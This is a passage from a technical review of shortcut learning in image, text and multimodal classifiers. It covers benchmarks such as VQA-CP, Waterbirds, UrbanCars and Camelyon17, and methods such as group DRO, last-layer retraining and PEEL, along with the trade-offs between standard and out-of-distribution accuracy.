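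Each method in the table below trains the same kind of model on the ordinary VQA v2 data, and its first three scores come from a single trained copy. The last column gives its score on VQA-CP, which requires separate training.

| Training method | Overall | Counterexamples | Easy | VQA-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.52 | 33.91 | 76.69 | 39.74 |
| RUBi | 61.88 | 32.25 | 75.03 | 44.23 |
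| Penalty on all answers | 62.96 | 33.26 | 76.18 | 48.50 |
| Learned-Mixin +H | 61.15 | 34.26 | 73.12 | 52.05 |
| Learned-Mixin +H with entropy term | 60.96 | 33.14 | 73.32 | 54.55 |
| Learned-Mixin +H with synthetic examples | 53.55 | 34.36 | 62.08 | 58.95 |
| Random images | 63.34 | 34.41 | 76.21 | 55.37 |
| Learning from Failure | 63.57 | 34.27 | 76.60 | 39.49 |

Six of the seven debiasing methods lowered overall accuracy, and none gained more than half a point on Counterexamples. Without repeated runs, gains this small could be noise. Learned-Mixin +H with synthetic examples has the highest VQA-CP score, 19 points above ordinary training. On VQA-CE, it gained 0.45 points on Counterexamples and lost 14.6 on Easy. Its gap between the two subsets is by far the smallest in the table, again because accuracy on Easy fell.

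VQA-CP was built to expose question-based priors, so a method could succeed on it without affecting shortcuts that involve objects. That would explain the lack of a gain on Counterexamples but not the losses on Easy. Only two methods, Random images and Learning from Failure, gained on Counterexamples with almost no loss overall. Learning from Failure is a more general method that was not designed for VQA-CP.

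Using a better model helped far more. ViLBERT, which had learned from a large collection of captioned images before training on VQA v2, scored 39.2% on Counterexamples and 80.5% on Easy, 5.3 and 3.8 points above the ordinary model in the table. As with RoBERTa-large on HANS, both scores rose, but a large gap between them remained.

### Use with current multimodal models

VQA-CP and GQA-OOD are still used, mostly in debiasing research. *OAD-Promoter* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used both to compare ways of answering questions with GPT-4, LLaMA 2 and LLaVA-1.5. Xu and colleagues also added Learned-Mixin +H and synthetic examples to earlier systems built on language models. For one of these systems, Prophet, the VQA-CP score rose from 53.4% to 55.3%, while accuracy on OKVQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, fell from 61.1% to 57.3%. They interpret the fall as a sign that Prophet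 had relied on language bias. It could equally mean that debiasing removed useful knowledge, since the overall scores are consistent with both explanations.

It is hard to treat a drop on VQA-CP as a direct measure of shortcut learning when the model did not train on VQA-CP's training set, though the survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) still presents such drops that way. *Revisiting Multi-Modal LLM Evaluation* (Lu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5's training data include VQA v2 and GQA. Since VQA-CP takes its test questions from the VQA v2 training and validation sets, such a model may already have seen many of them with their answers. The head and tail subsets of GQA-OOD avoid this problem as long as the model's training data exclude the GQA test questions.

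Even without such overlap, a re-split controls less when a model learned from other data. *TopoPerception* (2025) argues that current models, which researchers usually test without first training them on the benchmark, are vulnerable mainly to questions whose wording gives away the answer. The rules behind VQA-CE have a similar limit because they describe patterns in the VQA v2 training set.

Newer tests therefore tend to use images that conflict with what a model would expect. *VTK-Bench* (2026) describes VQA-CP as an earlier test of language bias and discusses more recent ones, including VLind-Bench, which uses images that contradict common sense. VLind-Bench also checks separately whether a model has the relevant knowledge and can see what the image shows. This helps to distinguish reliance on a prior from failure to perceive the image, which VQA-CP cannot do. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*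 (2026) studies nine models, including four sizes of Qwen3-VL, using VLind-Bench, yes-or-no questions from VQA v2, and a test of whether models report objects that aren't in the image. Other researchers compare a model's answers with and without the image, as *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) does for medical questions.

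## Waterbirds and UrbanCars: backgrounds planted in photographs

The shortcuts in visual question answering came with the data, so researchers had to infer them from patterns in the answers. Sagawa and colleagues planted the shortcut in Waterbirds themselves, so they know for every picture whether the shortcut points to the right answer. Waterbirds became the most widely used dataset for testing methods against shortcuts.

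They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new scenes. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water scenes show oceans and lakes, and the land scenes show forests. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background, which produces four groups of very unequal size:

| Group | Background | Training pictures | Share |
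|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | aligned | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | aligned | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbirds on water | conflicting | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | conflicting | 56 | 1.2% |

The test set has half of each kind of bird on each background, because the rarest group would otherwise have too few pictures for a reliable score. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four groups. Standard accuracy still weights the groups by their shares of the training set, so a one-point loss on aligned pictures cancels a 19-point gain on conflicting ones.

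### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss on the worst group, whereas ordinary training minimises the average loss. It gives each group a weight. After each training example, it multiplies the weight of that example's group by a factor that increases with the loss, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. It multiplies the model's update by the group's new weight, so groups with high losses have more influence until the model improves on them. The method needs a group label for every training picture.

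Group DRO often achieved little on its own. A large network can fit every training picture, which leaves group DRO almost no training errors to correct in any group. On the blond-hair task from CelebA, ordinary training and group DRO both scored 41.1% on the worst test group. On Waterbirds, group DRO scored 76.9%, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training.

Sagawa and colleagues then added a strong penalty on large weights, so that the network could no longer fit all the training pictures. Ordinary training then favoured the large groups, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 21.3%. Group DRO raised it to 84.6%. A further correction adds C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's number of training pictures and C is a constant. The added term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. This correction raised worst-group accuracy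 to 90.5% but lowered standard accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

After a wider search over settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% under ordinary training to 91.4%, but lowered standard accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5%. If accuracy on the conflicting pictures did not fall overall, accuracy on the aligned ones must have fallen by at least 3.7 points. Sampling all four groups equally often changed both scores less, giving 88.0% on the worst group and 95.1% standard accuracy. On MultiNLI, however, equal sampling lowered both scores.

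### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked whether a network that relies on the background has also learned to recognise the bird. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of matching backgrounds. They then tested each network on the usual pictures and on birds against plain grey:

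| Training pictures | Worst group, usual backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% matching | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% matching | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% matching | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey | 75.2 | 95.5 |

Even the network that never trained on a conflicting picture recognised birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as the one trained on grey. All of these networks had first trained on ImageNet, which probably taught them a lot about birds. The network in the last row, trained on grey, can't have learned from those pictures that water goes with waterbirds, yet its worst-group accuracy on the usual pictures was only 75.2%. A low score on this test may therefore reflect confusion from unfamiliar scenery rather than a shortcut learned from the training set.

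If the network has already learned the core feature, the remaining problem is how much weight its last layer gives that feature. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore replace only the last layer, fitting a new one on a small set of held-out pictures with equal numbers from each group. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights. Only the held-out pictures need group labels, and the retraining takes very little compute.

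The table gives each score before and after the intervention. The shortcut in MultiNLI is here a negation word.

| Dataset | Intervention | Standard accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 97.0 → 93.5 | 63.7 → 91.4 |
| Waterbirds | Last-layer retraining | 98.1 → 94.2 | 74.9 → 92.9 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 94.9 → 92.9 | 47.8 → 88.9 |
| CelebA | Last-layer retraining | 95.3 → 91.3 | 46.9 → 88.3 |
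| MultiNLI | Group DRO | 82.8 → 81.4 | 66.4 → 77.7 |
| MultiNLI | Last-layer retraining | 82.8 → 82.1 | 65.9 → 74.7 |

Worst-group accuracy rose and standard accuracy fell in all six comparisons. The drop in standard accuracy ranged from 0.7 points on MultiNLI to 4.0 points on CelebA, both with last-layer retraining.

The loss also depends on the pictures used for retraining. In the ImageNet-9 experiment described earlier, a network trained only on random backgrounds lost almost 13 points on original photographs. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on a mix of original and random-background photographs, accuracy on random backgrounds improved and accuracy on the originals fell only slightly.

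Last-layer retraining can't recover information the network has lost before the last layer. It worked less well when each training picture combined a car or truck with a handwritten digit that always predicted the label. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) address this in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* by fitting the new classifier to features selected from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several of the standard datasets.

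### Other kinds of shift

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*Change is Hard*, 2023) trained more than 10,000 models to find out how far such gains extend, using 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of photographs, text and medical records. They distinguish shortcuts from three other differences between training and test data. In the bird example, a background may be rare in training for both kinds of bird (attribute imbalance), one kind of bird may be rare (class imbalance), or the test may include a background that never appeared in training (attribute generalisation).

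Without group labels, the algorithms often raised worst-group accuracy for shortcuts and class imbalance, but they helped little with attribute imbalance and did not help with new attributes. Yang and colleagues then balanced the data for one part of the network at a time. When only the last layer trained on balanced data, worst-group accuracy rose by 8.1 points for shortcuts and 11.9 for class imbalance, but did not improve for attribute imbalance or new attributes. Balancing the data for the rest of the network raised it by 1.1 points for attribute imbalance and did not improve it for the other three. Success on Waterbirds is therefore poor evidence that a method will work on an unfamiliar background.

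Worst-group accuracy also depended on when training stopped. On six datasets, stopping when overall validation accuracy was highest gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the best reached in the same training runs. Stopping when accuracy on the worst class was highest lost only 1.8 points and needed no group labels. Two papers can therefore report very different worst-group scores for the same method if they chose different stopping points.

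Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are right, and worst-case precision is the lowest such share for any class. Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays show a disease. One model detects 60 of them and raises 30 false alarms, so its precision for the disease is 60/90, or 67%. Another detects 85 but raises 135 false alarms, so its precision is 85/220, or 39%. If the groups are the sick and the healthy, the second model has higher worst-group accuracy than the first (85% versus 60%) but lower standard accuracy (85% versus 93%).

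Yang and colleagues call the trade-off fundamental based on a correlation among trained models. But the same correlation would appear if the models differed mainly in how readily they predict the rare class, and a model that separates the classes better can improve on both measures. A doctor choosing between the two models above would still want to know about the 135 false alarms, which worst-group accuracy barely reflects.

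### UrbanCars: two shortcuts at once

Waterbirds has one planted shortcut, but real photographs usually contain several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars to study the effect of two. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Each car appears against an urban or rural background, with another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, pasted to its right. In training, the background and the object each match the car type 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both therefore match in 90.25% of the training images, only one conflicts in 9.5%, and both conflict in 0.25%.

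Worst-group accuracy would mostly reflect the pictures where both shortcuts conflict, so Li and colleagues report three subset gaps. Each has the form

gap = accuracy on the conflicting pictures − standard accuracy

The background gap is measured on pictures where only the background conflicts, the object gap on pictures where only the object conflicts, and the combined gap on pictures where both do. More negative values mean larger drops in accuracy.

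| Training method | Standard accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CutMix | 96.6 | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| Just Train Twice, 1 epoch | 95.9 | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, 2 epochs | 94.6 | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
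| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Balanced subset, background labels | 92.6 | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Balanced subset, object labels | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Balanced subset, both labels | 71.1 | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

When given labels for only one shortcut, group DRO narrowed the gap for that shortcut and widened the gap for the other. Last-layer retraining did the same, but to a lesser degree. CutMix, a general technique that pastes a patch of one training picture into another, narrowed the object gap but tripled the background gap.

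Just Train Twice is designed to work without labels for the training pictures. It trains a first model briefly, treats that model's errors as the conflicting examples, and gives them more weight when training a second model. The result depended on how long the first model trained. After one epoch (one pass through the data), an ordinary model's answers agreed with the background 83% of the time and with the object 61% of the time. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. The errors therefore identified mainly background conflicts after one epoch and object conflicts somewhat better after two, and the second model improved on whichever shortcut the errors had identified.

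The "balanced subset" rows come from ordinary training on a random subset in which all groups are the same size. With labels for both shortcuts, all three gaps nearly disappear, but standard accuracy is only 71.1%. On pictures where only the background conflicts, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 66.4%, and the gap narrowed only because standard accuracy fell even more. On pictures where both conflict, accuracy rose from 28.4% to 64.8%. Matching the size of the rarest groups means discarding most of the training set, which probably explains much of the drop in standard accuracy.

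Last Layer Ensemble, Li and colleagues' own method, did much better. It edits training pictures by swapping backgrounds or objects and trains a separate last layer on each type of edit. A small classifier then estimates which type of edit a test picture resembles and weights the last layers accordingly. The method lost only 0.9 points of standard accuracy, but it requires knowing both shortcuts in advance and being able to edit them.

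### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet that nobody had planted. Many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, but the carton pictures in the validation set do not. To test whether models rely on the watermark, they overlaid a similar transparent one on every validation picture and called the result ImageNet-W. The overall accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

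The shortcut probably doesn't account for all of that 26.7-point loss. The average probability that ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points. If its "carton" answers increased by about as much, most of its new errors were other wrong answers, perhaps because the watermark obscured part of the picture. The gain on actual cartons is more direct evidence of the shortcut, since a watermark that only obscured the picture should have lowered accuracy there too.

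Accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across the models tested. A large CLIP model lost only 4.4 points, but its accuracy on cartons still rose by 12 points.

Methods that reduced one shortcut on ImageNet often seemed to strengthen another. For instance, training on pictures with altered textures raised the gain on cartons from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three pictures out of the 50 validation pictures per class. Many of the other increases are only a few per cent of the original gap, so the evidence for a trade-off between shortcuts is much stronger on UrbanCars.

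### Why fixing one shortcut can hurt

It is tempting to conclude from a wider object gap that the model now relies more on the object, as Li and colleagues do. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers another explanation. The theory concerns a linear classifier with one core cue and several shortcuts that are independent given the label. Training on edited pictures can neutralise some of the shortcuts by making them random. When the core cue is right, the classifier's margin on a group of examples is

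margin = core strength + strengths of the remaining aligned shortcuts − strengths of the remaining conflicting shortcuts

The answer is right if the margin is positive. For logistic regression with unlimited data, a cue's strength is its log-odds, as in the earlier two-cue model. For max-margin classifiers trained on noiseless data, its strength is the square of its scale.

Suppose the core feature has strength 1 and the two shortcuts have strengths 2 and 1.5. If only the first shortcut conflicts, the margin is 1 − 2 + 1.5 = 0.5, and the answer is right. Neutralising the second shortcut removes the 1.5, so the margin becomes 1 − 2 = −1 and the answer is wrong.

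| Neutralised | Neither conflicts | First conflicts | Second conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Second shortcut | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| First shortcut | 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The worst margin nevertheless improved from −2.5 to −1. Alavi proves that neutralising another shortcut always improves the worst margin, so worst-group accuracy can't fall, although the accuracy of a particular group can. In the example, the group did worse because it lost a second shortcut that had happened to point the right way. Reliance on the first shortcut did not increase, since its strength stayed at 2.

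The classifier gets every group right once the core is stronger than all the remaining shortcuts together, so it isn't always necessary to neutralise every shortcut. With a core strength of 1.7, neutralising the first shortcut would have been enough.

Dropping shortcuts lowers standard accuracy when the core cue is sometimes wrong. If the strengths in the example are read as log-odds, the core cue is right 73.1% of the time and the two shortcuts are right 88.1% and 81.8% of the time. The best rule using all three cues scores 90.9% on the standard test set. The best rule without the second shortcut scores 88.1%, and the core cue alone scores 73.1%.

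Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation well. Balancing the backgrounds should make them irrelevant, so accuracy on pictures with a conflicting object should be the same whether or not the background also conflicts. With ordinary training, accuracy on these pictures was 86.4% when the background did not conflict and 28.4% when it did. With training on the subset balanced by background, the figures were 56.2% and 56.8%. The first fell by 30 points and the second rose by 28, as one would expect if the background had helped in the first case and hurt in the second. The smaller training set may have contributed to the fall.

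### Testing the theory on images

Alavi tested the theory on photographs of cats and dogs with four planted shortcuts: a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating. Each matched the label 95% of the time. A network with ordinary training scored 99.2% on the standard test and 0.0% on the worst group. Neutralising all four shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% the network could reach from the animals alone. Other networks tell cats from dogs far better, so the large loss in standard accuracy reflects the limits of this network and its 8,000 training pictures.

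Alavi trained networks with every combination of neutralised shortcuts and measured how each group's accuracy changed when one more shortcut was neutralised. Of the 512 comparisons, 72.5% showed a significant change, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction. Accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points where the newly neutralised shortcut had helped by counteracting a conflicting one.

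Further changes were predicted not to affect a group once all its conflicting shortcuts were neutral, but such groups lost 8.5 points. The prediction assumes that the core cue leads to the right answer, but this network often misclassified the animal from that cue alone, and the remaining shortcuts had been correcting those errors.

The second experiment used bird pictures like those in Waterbirds, with a watermark as an additional shortcut and a network that had first trained on ImageNet:

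| Neutralised | Only background conflicts | Only watermark conflicts | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 97.3 | 66.5 |
| Background | – | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| Watermark | 86.2 | – | 85.8 |
| Both | – | – | 98.2 |

As predicted, both single interventions lowered accuracy on the other shortcut's group and raised the worst-group score. The last row also helps show whether the loss of standard accuracy on Waterbirds is avoidable. Ordinary training had a standard accuracy of 98.9%. An average can't be lower than its worst group, so neutralising both shortcuts reduced standard accuracy by at most 0.7 points. The birds alone evidently contain nearly all the information needed, at least when the edits are exact.

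Automatically generated edits are less reliable. An editor may change the bird while the picture keeps its old label, which teaches the model to ignore the core feature. When Alavi neutralised only the background, with this mistake in 5% of the edits, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Neutralising both shortcuts made training more tolerant of mistakes, as the theory predicts. But the original estimates of how many it could tolerate were too high, and matched the results only after Alavi corrected them for the unequal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds.

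Alavi's full method, PEEL, searches for shortcuts by measuring how much each type of edit changes the model's confidence. It then trains on edited pictures and repeats the search. The table compares worst-group accuracy on the two standard datasets, with every method run by Alavi:

| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1 | 20.0 |
| Group DRO | 86.3 | 80.5 |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.2 | 86.9 |
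| ShortcutProbe | 85.6 | 88.5 |
| PEEL, exact edits | 94.0 | 94.1 |
| PEEL variant, generated edits | 80.0 | 72.0 |

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) looks for features that pictures of different classes share when the model gives them the same answer, then retrains the last layer so that those features no longer help. Without group labels, it did better on UrbanCars than group DRO and last-layer retraining, which both need them.

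The score for last-layer retraining on UrbanCars should be read with some caution, because Alavi reports 86.9% accuracy on the worst group, while Li and colleagues' figures imply only 44.5% on pictures where both shortcuts conflict. The difference might come from the pictures used for retraining, since Kirichenko and colleagues found that held-out pictures worked much better than reused training pictures.

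Alavi's work also shows a weakness in tests that change one shortcut at a time. With eight planted shortcuts in the cat and dog pictures, changing one rarely changed the model's answer, because the other seven still supported the original answer. A search based on changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while the search based on confidence found all eight. A model can therefore score well on examples where a single shortcut conflicts with the label and still rely heavily on that shortcut.

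### When adversarial training strengthens a shortcut

Adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand tiny worst-case changes to its input, did not reduce reliance on backgrounds in Xiao and colleagues' tests. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) uses a linear model to explain why it may increase this reliance.

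An attacker with a fixed budget can shift a linear model's output by at most the budget times the size of the model's weights. How to measure that size depends on how the budget limits the perturbation. Suppose a core feature and a shortcut have the same scale and nearly always agree. A model can put a weight of 1 on the core or a weight of 0.5 on each, with almost the same output:

| What the budget limits | Relevant size of the weights | Core only | Half on each |
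|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all changes (ℓ1) | largest weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| Square root of the sum of squared changes (ℓ2) | square root of the sum of squared weights | 1 | 0.71 |
| Largest single change (ℓ∞) | sum of the weights | 1 | 1 |

Under the first two limits, using the shortcut makes the model harder to attack because the attacker has to divide the budget between two features. Under the ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change each feature by the full budget, so using the shortcut has no such benefit. But if the shortcut is three times larger in scale, a weight of one-sixth on it contributes as much to the output as a weight of 0.5 would at the original scale. The weights then add up to 0.67, and using the shortcut makes the model harder to attack under this limit too.

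Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten with ℓ2 and ten with ℓ∞ perturbations. On ImageNet-9, they measured the gap as accuracy with backgrounds from the right class minus accuracy with random backgrounds. This gap was larger than with ordinary training in nine of the ten ℓ2 networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks. For Waterbirds, they retrained only the last layer, using the usual unbalanced data. The accuracy gap between pictures with matching and conflicting backgrounds was larger than with ordinary training in all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks.

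Because adversarial training also lowers standard accuracy, Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on two OOD tests by its standard accuracy. On ImageNet-C, which blurs or otherwise corrupts the whole picture, this ratio was about the same for all the networks. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual places, it was lower for the adversarially trained networks. ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and the objects' rotation, so the ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds results are better evidence about backgrounds.

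## Camelyon17: comparing thousands of models on tumour slides

Most of the studies so far compared a model with and without an intervention. Researchers can also look for a conflict by training many models on the same data and checking whether those with higher standard accuracy do better or worse on an OOD test. If models gain standard accuracy by using shortcuts that fail on the OOD test, their OOD scores should fall as their standard accuracy rises. In most such comparisons both rise together. Camelyon17 is one of the exceptions and has been studied closely.

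Camelyon17 consists of small images of breast-cancer tissue from five hospitals. The task is to say whether an image contains tumour, and the test slides come from a hospital that supplied none of the training slides. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, so a model may rely on colours or textures that are related to tumour differently at the new hospital. The test doesn't isolate any one of these cues, so it is an OOD test rather than a controlled subset.

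### Near-linear trends

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted their OOD accuracy against their standard accuracy. On many datasets, the points fell close to a straight line after a probit transform of both axes. This transform replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. It stretches the scale near 100%, where one percentage point can be half the remaining errors.

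For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected in nearly the same way as the original, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy. For 162 satellite image classifiers tested on images from later years, it accounted for 98.4%. Longer training, more data of the same kind and changes in model size moved models along the line but not off it.

Miller and colleagues explain the trend with a linear classifier and two bell-shaped classes. Between training and testing, the distance between the class centres changes by a factor α, the spread changes by a factor γ, and the centres also move in a random direction. With many inputs, this gives

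probit of OOD accuracy ≈ (α / γ) × probit of standard accuracy

If α/γ is 0.7, models with standard accuracies of 84.1% and 97.7% have OOD accuracies of about 75.8% and 91.9%. The random movement hardly matters because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to any given classifier. A shortcut that reverses is different because training has already aligned the classifier with it, so the theory gives no reason to expect a rising line on a test where a shortcut fails.

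A larger study, *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, 2022), fine-tuned over 31,000 networks and compared 172 pairs of standard and OOD test sets. Only some pairs produced a clear rising line. On others, models with nearly equal standard accuracy had very different OOD accuracies, every model did badly on the OOD test, or the two scores seemed unrelated. But they never saw a falling line, and they advised focusing on standard accuracy to improve OOD accuracy. They accepted that trade-offs may exist, but thought them uncommon on test sets not chosen adversarially.

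Camelyon17 was already an exception in the study by Miller and colleagues. Models with 95% standard accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove this variation, though strong data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) reduced it. The variation shows that standard accuracy predicts OOD accuracy poorly on this dataset, but it does not show that improving one worsens the other.

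### Ten networks and a thousand last layers

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for a falling trend inside that scatter. They took ten networks of the same design that the dataset's creators had trained from different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten further seeds and ten training lengths, from one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 models.

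These models had very similar standard accuracies, so the team also trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty that pushed them to use different features:

total loss = classification loss + λ × diversity loss

The diversity loss is computed from the copies' gradients. For each training image, a copy's gradient shows how strongly its highest answer score responds to each feature from the fixed network. The loss multiplies the gradients of two copies feature by feature, adds up the products, and repeats this for all 276 pairs of copies and every image. If two copies depend only on the first of two features, with gradients (1, 0) and (1, 0), the pair contributes 1. If one of them switches to the second feature, the gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the pair contributes 0. Switching to useless features would increase a copy's classification loss, because the copy would give fewer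 right answers. Teney and colleagues set λ to 10 because this gave a wide range of standard accuracies.

With ordinary training, the results depended on the number of epochs but little on the retraining seed. For nearly all ten networks, OOD accuracy tended to fall as standard accuracy rose, although the range of standard accuracies was so narrow that the trend is sometimes visible only in an enlarged plot. The trend was much clearer in the diverse models. Among the least accurate of them, both scores rose together, but past a certain point OOD accuracy fell as standard accuracy kept rising, perhaps because the models had begun to learn details peculiar to the training hospitals.

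Earlier studies missed the falling trends because of how they selected and plotted their models. Teney and colleagues showed this by replotting only their ordinary models trained for ten epochs, with all ten networks on one plot. The trends vanished and left a vertical line like those that Wenzel and colleagues had found. The trend lies mostly between epochs, so fixing the number of epochs removes it. Pooling the networks hides what remains, because OOD accuracy differs far more between networks than it changes when one network is retrained. A study that keeps only the models with the highest standard accuracy has the same problem.

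The diverse models are unusual and few people would deploy one, but they show that the same features allow for classifiers with lower standard accuracy and higher OOD accuracy that ordinary training does not find. The trade-off may still be avoidable, since Teney and colleagues note that the best methods on Camelyon17 use extra knowledge about the task and exceed the highest standard and OOD accuracies in their experiments.

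### Five further datasets

The team repeated the comparison on five other datasets, without the diversity loss. They used ordinary training and several simple alternatives, such as balancing the classes, with ten seeds each. They plotted the scores after every epoch.

| Dataset | OOD score | Relation to standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint abstracts, 172 subject categories | accuracy in another period | clear trade-off |
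| Waterbirds | worst-group accuracy | clear trade-off |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | worst-group accuracy | trade-off when fine-tuning the whole model, minimal when training only the last layer |
| Yearbook portraits, male or female | accuracy in another period | mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the best models |
| Hospital records, readmission of patients | accuracy in another period | mostly positive |

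Teney and colleagues count the first four as cases of inverse correlation. The evidence is strong for the first two and weaker for the portraits, where a rising trend covers most of the range. They point out that the best models are at the top of that range, so even a small trade-off there can determine which one a researcher selects. For Waterbirds and CivilComments, the second score is accuracy on the worst group, so the conflict is the familiar one between average accuracy and accuracy on a small group.

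### A linear model of the trade-off

To show how a falling trend can arise, Teney and colleagues used linear regression with core features and shortcuts. Core features determine the target, apart from some noise, in the same way everywhere. Each shortcut equals the target plus noise, and the amount of noise differs between the standard and OOD data. They proved that adding a shortcut to the model lowers its standard error and, if the noise changes enough, raises its OOD error.

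In the simplest case, the target is a core feature plus noise with variance 1, so a model that uses only the core feature has a mean squared error of 1 on both tests. Now add a shortcut whose noise has variance 0.25 in training. The best prediction becomes

0.2 × core feature + 0.8 × shortcut

Using the shortcut lowers the error on the standard test from 1 to 0.2. On the OOD test, the error is 0.04 + 0.64 × v, where v is the variance of the shortcut's noise. With v = 4, the error is 2.6, far worse than without the shortcut. With v = 1, it is 0.68, so the shortcut still helps even though it is four times as noisy. At v = 1.5, the error is the same with or without the shortcut.

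In this example, the shortcut becomes less reliable but never reverses, while the model relies on it as much as before. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* derives a similar condition, in which the correlation between shortcut and label either reverses or becomes sufficiently weak. Neither result identifies the cue behind the falling trends in Camelyon17. The regression also compares models with and without a feature, whereas the classifiers in the experiment all had the same features but weighted them differently.

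### Fitting wrong labels exactly

Label noise can turn a positive correlation between standard and OOD accuracy into a negative one. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed this first on Colored MNIST, the digit task with colour as a shortcut. They varied the share of wrong training labels and the width of a small network, and trained every network until it reproduced all its training labels, including the wrong ones. Networks with higher standard accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy when few labels were wrong, but lower OOD accuracy when many were.

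The second experiment separates the conditions. The task was to classify satellite images, and the region of the world matched the label for 90% of the training images. Sanyal and colleagues trained about 400 networks in all:

| Wrong labels added | Region predicts the label | Network fits every training label | Relation between the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | positive |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | negative |
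| Yes | Yes | No | positive, but weaker |
| Yes | No | not stated | almost none |

The falling trend appeared only when the training data had both wrong labels and a shortcut and when the network fitted those labels exactly. Stopping training early, penalising large weights or using a narrower network could prevent the exact fit, and the trend then rose again. The noise probability was 0.5, which is far more label noise than most curated datasets contain. Teney and colleagues also found a falling trend, without adding any noise.

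A core feature can't help a model memorise a wrong label, because it indicates the right one. The model has to use nuisance features instead, which are irrelevant to the task but happen to distinguish that training example from others. Larger training sets contain more wrong labels in total, so the model relies on more nuisance features. It also learns the core feature better, and its standard accuracy rises.

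For a linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues proved that OOD errors become likely under three conditions. The weights on the nuisance features must not be too small, the OOD shift must on average push against those weights, and many examples must have small margins. Suppose k nuisance features each have a weight of 1, the shift moves each of them by γ in the harmful direction on average, with a random spread of σ, and the largest margin is m. If m is at most kγ, an example in the positive class that the classifier got right becomes an error with a probability of at least

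1 − exp(−k × (γ − m/k)² / (2σ²))

With γ = 0.25, σ = 1 and m = 5, this minimum is 3% for 25 nuisance features and 86% for 100. It rises because the harmful pushes add up across features, while the random parts partly cancel.

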